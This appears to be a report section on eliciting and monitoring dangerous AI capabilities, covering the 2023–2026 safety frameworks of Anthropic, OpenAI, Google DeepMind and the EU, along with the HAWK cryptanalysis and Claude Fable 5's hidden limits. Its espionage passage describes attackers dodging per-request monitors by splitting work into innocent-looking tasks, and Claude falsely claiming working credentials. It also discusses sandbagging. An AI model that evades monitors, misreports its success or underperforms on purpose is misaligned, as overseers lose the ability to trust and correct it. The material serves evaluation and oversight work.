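To check the method, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that didn't refuse requests write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely two Claude models and their base models were to give a particular harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the questions to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast the highest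 probability among 90,000.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error across all the forecasts was even larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. This suggests that some forecasts were very far off. But the straight line underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so it was less likely to give false reassurance.

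The harmful answer in these tests was one fixed sentence, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 questions and looked for a keyword that would make an answer useful. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst question would get such an answer on more than half of attempts. They also found that the overall chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is very likely to produce one, as in the 1-in-1,000 example.

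The forecasts covered deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. That seems optimistic, because the line is based on ten data points and nobody has checked it over the millionfold increase from 1,000 queries to a billion.

The method also assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries and that the model, tools and token budget stay fixed. Jones and colleagues did not study determined attackers who read the refusals and adjust their next attempt. Operators can therefore use the forecast to estimate what a million users will get through the volume of their queries, but not what one user will get with a new scaffold.

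### Allowing for better methods

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for the gains from new methods. They reviewed five kinds of improvement that people make to a finished model: tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning data. A gain of 7 points on one benchmark may be much harder to get than 7 points on another, so they asked how much more computing a developer would have to spend on training to get the same gain. This is the *compute-equivalent gain*. If S(C) is the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C, and a method raises the score by Δ, the gain is the factor g for which

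S(gC) = S(C) + Δ

Suppose scores on a benchmark rise by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute. Then a new scaffold that adds Δ points has a compute-equivalent gain, g, of 10^(Δ/10). A scaffold that adds 7 points has a gain of about 5, and one that adds 13 points has a gain of about 20.

Most methods in the survey had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A small group could therefore get an improvement that would have cost the developer several times its training budget.

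These figures came from published results, not new experiments, and they depend heavily on the benchmark. If a tenfold increase in training compute had added 20 points in the example, the 7-point scaffold would have a gain of only 2.2. Later measurements are more mixed. METR found no significant gain from its own extra tools or from commercial coding agents, while Starace got up to 28 more points from a recent model by changing the scaffold. The 2023 range is probably a fair guide to what basic techniques add to a model tested without them. An operator needs more recent evidence for a model that has already been tested with those techniques.

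The most relevant evidence for setting a safety margin is the developer's own record of how much its models' scores rose between tests. Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards to any model that can solve half of a set of dangerous tasks, and a new model solves 12 out of 40, or 30%. Two standard errors come to about 14 points, so the true success rate with exactly the same method could be as high as 44%. If new methods raised the scores of the developer's last few models by up to 8 points between tests, adding those 8 points gives 52%. That is above the 50% threshold, so the developer should add the safeguards now.

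Adding the two allowances together is cautious, since the model is unlikely to be at the top of both ranges. But the 8 points could easily be too low, because three or four earlier models are a small sample. A developer that tests each model only once, without retesting old models with new methods, has no data from which to calculate a margin.

### Testing against a stand-in

A developer can try to make sure that users won't get more out of a model than the testers did, instead of estimating how much more they will get. Redwood Research describes this as replacing the people the developer is worried about with a *bounding adversary* who is at least as dangerous. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors who attack the model before release. Probably fewer than 100 lone terrorists would try to use the model, and most would be less skilled than the contractors, so they should also fail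 at whatever the team fails to do.

This answers part of Barnett and Thiergart's objection that evaluators must search better than attackers. Evaluators need only search better than the attackers the safeguards are meant to stop, which a developer can judge by comparing the two groups' numbers, skills and time. If a model might be sandbagging, the developer can similarly test a stand-in that represents how badly the model could plausibly behave, such as a copy fine-tuned to do the dangerous task as well as possible.

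The comparison is valid only while conditions stay the same. No team can match everyone who works on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and a lone attacker can read what those people publish. Redwood proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones. The developer repeats the test whenever these methods improve, and the team can use the same published research as the attackers. If the team now succeeds, the developer can add filters or withdraw the service.

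The stand-in can become outdated between tests. If someone publishes a better scaffold a week after one test and the next is six months away, the stand-in will fail to represent attackers for almost six months. A developer can shorten that period by watching for new techniques and trying the promising ones immediately.

Redwood accepts that the approach does not work for open weights. The developer would need a stand-in for all future machine-learning research, and Redwood thinks the developer probably can't produce one. Nobody can recall published weights, so before publishing them the developer would have to choose a margin large enough to cover every later improvement.

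### Anthropic's changing rules

Anthropic has revised its rules for retesting models several times since 2023, and the change notes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) give some of the reasons. The rules use a measure called *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in efficiency. If a developer uses three times as much computing and gets three times as much from each unit, effective compute rises ninefold.

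| Version | In force from | When to test or report | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | Sixfold buffer |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Fourfold rise, or six months of improvements after training | Informal estimates of future gains |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Risk report every three to six months, with extra updates for some new models | No fixed figure |
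| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same, but a report may describe the position up to 30 days before publication | No fixed figure |

Under the first version, a test was meant to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute away from a dangerous ability. A model that had only just passed could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still have a safety margin of 1.5. But Davidson and colleagues' estimates, published three months later, show how quickly new methods could use up that margin. A fourfold increase from training, combined with a scaffold worth a factor of five, would multiply effective compute by 20, well over the factor of six. The tests every three months were meant to catch such gains, as long as the testers knew about the new methods.

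Version 2.0 dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic said the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large it should be. Instead, the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This case had to include elicitation that matched the expected efforts of attackers, and informal estimates of how later research would affect the scores. Anthropic also doubled the interval between tests to six months, because testing every three months had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

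This was more honest than a precise figure that nobody could justify, but it also removed something outsiders could check. They can see whether a company has kept to a factor of six much more easily than they can judge whether an informal estimate was reasonable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced much of the earlier system with *risk reports*, which describe a model's abilities, how someone could misuse it, and the safeguards in place. Versions 3.1 to 3.3 followed in April and May 2026, and version 3.3 changed the rules for updates between reports. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, requires an extra analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also requires one within 30 days of the company deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks in certain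 areas than the models it has already analysed publicly.

Both of these triggers concern new models, so neither applies if a user finds a scaffold that makes last year's model far better at breaking into computers. The regular reports cover every model on public release, so the company should consider the discovery within six months, but the policy doesn't say it has to rerun the old tests with the new scaffold. Version 2.0 covered this case more directly by requiring a new assessment after six months of improved methods, even without a new model.

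The consequences of a bad result also changed. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments the company won't follow. GovAI values the new reports, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

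### The EU code

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, calls for new assessments both on regular dates and after certain events. Companies that sign it define *trigger points* for lighter tests throughout a model's life. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider access for users, a larger computing budget per task or a new tool. The last three can let users get more from a model even if its weights don't change.

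Under the code, testers are supposed to use state-of-the-art elicitation in the full evaluations. They have to match both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected conditions of use, such as the tools and scaffold customers will have. They are also supposed to reduce the risk of both ordinary under-elicitation and sandbagging, for instance by varying the computing budget, scaffold and prompts and by fine-tuning the model.

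The code also requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, though it gives no figure. The margin must account for improvements in capability after the assessment, the possibility that the tests under-elicited the model, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The last of these again requires a company to go back to old models and check how far off its estimates were.

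After release, signatories monitor how people use the model and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. They have to update a model's report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined their case that its risks are acceptable. Possible causes include further training, new tools, more computing per task, a serious incident or a better method of evaluation. If a deliberate change, such as adding a tool, requires an update, signatories have to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

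A company must also update its reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. One exception is for a model whose capabilities, propensities and tools have not changed since the last report. Under the definition of capability used here, a better prompt reveals more of a model's capability without changing it, so a company could read this exception as excusing it from re-examining an old model. The general duty to update when new evidence undermines the original case should prevent that, but only if the company looks for such evidence.

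Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties whether or not a company signs. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and other companies have to show it another way. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even with these powers, the AI Office still has to judge whether a six-monthly update contains a serious new test or merely repeats the old conclusion.

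### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's rules have also moved away from retesting after a fixed amount of progress. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 revision relies mainly on events. It applies to new frontier models, smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and significant changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or publishing its weights. The last category is useful because it covers changes in access even when the model stays the same, but improvements that outsiders discover on their own are harder to fit into these categories.

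Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 version sets an *alert threshold* for each dangerous ability, meant to warn when a model might acquire it before the next round of tests. This ties the safety margin to the time between tests, which is sensible because a company that tests half as often needs to allow for about twice as much progress, though it still has to estimate how fast models are improving.

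### An outside check on Anthropic's own estimate

In 2026, METR checked how well Anthropic had made that kind of estimate. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the use of AI in AI research, which is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which its models improve and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but said the increase had not reached a factor of two.

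*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "about two" would have been a more informative description of the result than "below two".

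The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but it put the public estimate on the reassuring side of a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. As with a capability test, a company that leaves no margin for error and waits for its central estimate to pass the threshold has a good chance of acting too late.

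METR published its own estimate on the same day in November. It had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training data and staff surveys, and had interviewed about 15 employees, but it had not tried the unreleased models itself. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

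The public evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Access to internal models raised the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had estimated the factor at about 1.7 in a recent system card, before the newest internal models were in the data.

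METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

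Even so, this was a much better check than METR's earlier ones. In a May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that a staff survey included too few people and too little detail to show much about the overall risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. A reviewer who sees only the finished report can find weak reasoning in it, but needs the underlying data to make a separate estimate.

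Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued the day after it came out that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the company had just told investors in a filing that it might "imminently" do so. Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

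All of this concerns how fast successive models improve, not how much more people could get from one fixed model, so an operator can't use the factor of two as an elicitation gap. But the rate of improvement does affect how long a margin lasts for a company that keeps training new models. In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year when progress is twice as fast. Over six months, it grows threefold at the normal rate and ninefold at the doubled rate. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy would have covered six months of normal progress, but at the doubled rate it would run out in just under five months.

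## Noticing new abilities once people use the model

If a developer retests its models every six months, users have plenty of time to find abilities the testers missed. Between full retests, the developer can analyse how people use the model, follow up on reports from users and researchers, and rerun a fixed set of tests on the live product.

### What an operator can see

Staff can't read millions of private conversations, so developers use software to summarise them. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses a model to summarise each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries and writes a description of each group for staff to read. To protect privacy, it discards groups with too few users. It can show how many people use a chat model for homework, but it is badly suited to finding a new ability, which may first appear in one person's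 conversations.

Random samples also tend to miss rare events. If 20 conversations out of 10 million show a new ability and the operator examines a random 1% of the 10 million, the sample has only an 18% chance of including any of the 20. Someone would then have to recognise the new ability in the conversation.

Developers can instead run a lightweight classifier on every conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills, describes probes for three kinds of request. The first kind is for things that hardly anyone needs for a good reason, such as computer worms. The second is for writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), and the third is for finding flaws, which is usually harmless. The probes recorded these requests without blocking them, so that partners could use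 the model for defence. However, the probes could only detect categories that Anthropic had chosen in advance, so a request to find a mathematical weakness in an encryption scheme might not have triggered any of them.

Monitoring can still provide evidence that no laboratory test could. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The targets were real, unlike the simulated networks in most evaluations. But the attackers had divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks, so a monitor that checked each request separately could miss the attack. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained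 login details that didn't work, so an analyst who believed its messages would have overestimated its success.

Developers see only part of how people use their models. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it on their own computers without sending the developer anything. Customers who connect their own software to a closed model do send it text, but the developer doesn't see how that software chooses prompts, tests the answers or combines them. Some business customers also have agreements that the developer will keep no record of their conversations. A lack of warning signs in the logs is therefore no evidence about what people are doing with open weights, and only weak evidence about what customers are doing with their own software. For an open model, the developer has to rely on public reports and its own further attempts to elicit abilities.

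Users try many more methods than a developer could, but their reports need checking. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. An operator who receives such a report should ask for the full transcript, the model version and the settings, then try to reproduce the result on the same weights.

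Rerunning fixed tests is most useful for catching changes that the operator has made. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that developers complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code and made it worse. A fixed test run daily would show when such a change happened. Fixed tests leave out newly published methods, so the operator should also rerun some of the questions using those methods.

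### The HAWK attack

In April 2026, Anthropic's security tests already showed that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. It solved all 35 of the Cybench security puzzles that the company used, on each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers found that its performance was still improving at their token limit, and Anthropic calls their results a lower bound in its system card.

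Anthropic also had the model search real software for unknown flaws. It found some in widely used cryptography libraries, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, attributed all of them to programming mistakes, not the underlying mathematics. The team concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because software can confirm such errors automatically and partly because the team had experience with them. These reasons were sensible, but they made the search depend on what the testers could check.

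In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the same model had found a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. One researcher worked with the model for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

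HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a particular kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow a faster attack, but not that an attacker could find such a symmetry. Mythos Preview found one. Straznickas and Weis write in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the main step is now finding the shortest vectors in lattices with about half as many dimensions as the key size. For HAWK-512 that means 257 dimensions, while the best earlier attack worked on blocks of 452.

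The estimated number of basic operations needed to recover a HAWK-512 key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about 4 trillion, but that is still far too many to carry out. For HAWK-256, the smallest size, the number fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and the researchers recovered a key in a few hours on one server. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they withdrew HAWK from the competition the day after the announcement.

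None of the April tests described in the system card asked the model for a new attack on a published algorithm, so they did not produce a false negative for this ability. Cybench includes cryptography puzzles, but their makers put the flaws there on purpose. Without an April score for this kind of work, nobody can calculate an elicitation gap.

### Would a larger test have found it?

The model had already solved nearly all the tests of this kind, so more of them would have added little. Anthropic needed a test of a different skill, which *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) now provides. It contains 191 cryptographic schemes, 49 of which have known practical attacks. A model has to write a program that breaks each scheme, and the program is then run against new secret keys to check that it works. The table shows how many schemes each model broke in at least one of two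 attempts. The last column counts schemes with no known practical attack, most of which the researchers also tested in weakened versions.

| Model | Known practical attack (49 schemes) | No known practical attack, broken in at least one version (142 schemes) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 32 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 |

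Many of the successes in the last column came from programming mistakes or from how the researchers had weakened a scheme. But Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found the same new attack on the full version of SpoC, an encryption scheme from an earlier US competition. The attack recovers the whole key with only two queries. These results don't show how Mythos Preview, an older model than Mythos 5, would have scored in April. Given what it did to HAWK, though, a similar test would very likely have revealed that it was good at this work.

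Finding the HAWK attack itself before release would have been harder. Fluri and colleagues report that when the model failed on known attacks, it had usually identified the right weakness but then run out of time or budget. A benchmark with modest limits would therefore probably have missed an attack that took 60 hours. Even with that much time, the result may have depended on luck, since one copy of Mythos Preview rejected the central idea as infeasible before a second copy made it work.

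The choice of prompt could also have hidden the ability. In a separate project, Anthropic asked the model to improve attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first it wouldn't work on the problem because it considered progress impossible. A researcher told it that models tended to give up on this task and needed plenty of prompting, and it then rewrote its scaffold to look for new ideas. After a few more messages telling it not to settle for easier targets, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. METR would probably class the first failures as spurious, and a test that repeated the original prompt hundreds of times might have produced hundreds of them.

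Checking the answers was a bigger obstacle than money. Anthropic had spent almost $20,000 on a thousand searches of a single operating system in its April tests and could have afforded $100,000 for HAWK, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result. A developer could make checking easier by choosing targets such as HAWK-256, where recovering a key proves that the attack works.

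A well-chosen test before release could therefore have shown that Mythos Preview could find new weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, even if the test never included HAWK. That would have been enough for a decision about access. But someone would have had to think of testing cryptography research separately from hacking, and there will always be other skills that nobody has thought of testing.

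### Discoveries by outside users

Anthropic's own researchers found the HAWK attack, using a model that the public couldn't use. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026), by a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, describes work with generally available models. On 25 June, another group had published a possible attack on HAWK that would run in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time would grow fairly slowly as keys got longer. The attack relied on four untested assumptions. Saarinen spent two days and a few hundred prompts building a version of it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both already available in early June.

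The experiments suggested that one assumption was wrong. A step the attack needed succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at the smallest size and in none of 51 trials at twice that size. The second result is weak evidence on its own, because 51 trials would have a 70% chance of producing no successes even at the first success rate. But the number of possibilities that determines how often the step succeeds had also grown about 360-fold. Saarinen published this analysis on 5 July, three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, and the group behind the attack later accepted that the assumption was invalid.

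By 16 August, Saarinen had also used AI to develop a new variant of an attack on McEliece, an older family of encryption schemes. The new variant solved five puzzles from a public contest that had ended in 2024. The puzzles' labels indicate how much work a simple search would take. No one had solved a puzzle labelled above 83 by the deadline, and Saarinen's five ranged from 129 to 252. Saarinen published the secret keys, so anyone can check the solutions.

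The labels exaggerate the advance because the new method does not search in that way. It solved the puzzle labelled 252 in about six minutes on a laptop but needed four and a half hours on a server for the one labelled 129. The mathematicians who published the original attack in 2026 also deserve part of the credit. The variant works only for certain settings and doesn't break the standard version of McEliece.

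It is unclear how much of this the models could have done without an expert. Saarinen says that they can't reliably do very advanced work from a single prompt, and describes planning the steps, asking for tests and having models from different companies check each other. A skilled attacker could realistically work the same way, so an operator worried about such attackers has no reason to discount the result. The operator could find out what an amateur could do by giving the same models and problem to people without Saarinen's training. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have known about these abilities before Saarinen published anything. But the dates show that a single academic was getting new results from ordinary commercial models within weeks, and an attacker who did the same probably wouldn't publish them.

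### Has the ability changed, or only the behaviour?

Users often report that a model has become better or worse, and a badly designed test can seem to confirm these reports. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March 2023 version got 97.6% right and the June version got 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

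Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither was really checking the numbers. A model can get very different scores from such habits without any change in its ability:

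| What the model does | 500 primes | 500 other numbers | Both sets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "not prime" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Works out every answer correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues later added 500 numbers that weren't prime. On the mixed set, the score still fell from 84% to 51%. The 84% doesn't fully fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since a version that nearly always answered "prime" would score about 50%. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. If so, a prompt that got it to reason that way might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

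Their programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the test didn't check whether the code was correct. The formatting would annoy a customer whose software ran the answers automatically, but removing it takes one line of code.

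An operator investigating a report of this kind should first pin the version by using a dated copy of the model that the developer doesn't update. OpenAI offered dated copies of both GPT-4 versions, so Narayanan and Kapoor could check the original result. Next, the operator should balance the test set so that a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. The operator should then put equal effort into eliciting the best performance from each version, and compare the results using the same tools, token budget and number of attempts.

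Suppose the old version scores 70% with the original prompt and the new one scores 40%. After equal work on prompts for each, they score 74% and 75%. The new version behaves differently by default, but there is no sign that it has lost the ability. If the new version had reached only 45%, it might have lost the ability, or it might need a method that nobody had tried. Evidence of a gain is stronger than evidence of a loss. If the new version reaches 95% and the old one stays at 74% despite the same effort, the update has probably made the model more capable, or at least made the ability much easier to bring out. The operator can make this comparison only if it has kept the old weights.

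### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

People who pin a version assume that the same model answers every question. This isn't true of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that the two models have the same weights, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards. When a classifier detects a request about subjects such as hacking or biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified.

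Anthropic originally treated requests about building leading language models differently. Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's activations or using a small amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic wrote that this "will not be visible to the user" and estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It has since removed this wording from the card, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves it.

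Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 might help other developers build powerful systems with similar risks but weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company wanted a technical barrier against those most willing to break the terms. One argument for hiding such a barrier is that people trying to get round it can learn from visible refusals which attempts have failed.

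For outside evaluators, though, the hidden limits made a low score on this kind of work almost impossible to interpret, because Fable 5 might have lacked the skill or Anthropic might have held the model back. The 0.03% figure gave them little reassurance, since it was an average over all traffic, and a benchmark about training language models consists largely of the kind of request that the limits targeted. Repeating the test wouldn't have helped either, as the same limits could have applied every time.

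Researchers and developers objected strongly. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, some worried that academics would no longer be able to benchmark the model. Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic said that it would make the limits visible and send these requests to Opus 4.8 as well. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, but warned that harmless requests might now set off the safeguards more often. The filters were already so sensitive that the question "What is protein?" had triggered one that day.

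When the switch between models is visible, a tester can measure the uncertainty. Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks. Fable 5 answers 70 and gets 50 right, and Opus 4.8 answers the other 30 and gets 10 right. The product scores 60%, but Fable 5's own score could be from 50% to 80%, depending on how it would have done on the other 30 tasks. If the limits were hidden, the tester would see only a single score and could not calculate this range.

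The range can still be too wide to be useful. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that, according to Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, but a test of hacking skills could trigger the switch on nearly every task. On such tests Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8, even though its weights can do much better. Fluri and colleagues couldn't evaluate Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 because the safeguards blocked their cryptography tasks. They could test Mythos 5 only because they were working with researchers at Anthropic.

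To settle these doubts, a developer can give trusted evaluators the same weights with the safeguards switched off, along with a record of any other changes to prompts or activations. The evaluators should run every task on both this version and the public one, including ordinary tasks that trigger no safeguards, where the two should score about the same. If the unrestricted version scored higher on the sensitive tasks, the difference would show how much the safeguards were lowering the public version's score. If the unrestricted version also failed, the evaluators could rule out the safeguards as the cause and look for better prompts or fine-tune a copy.
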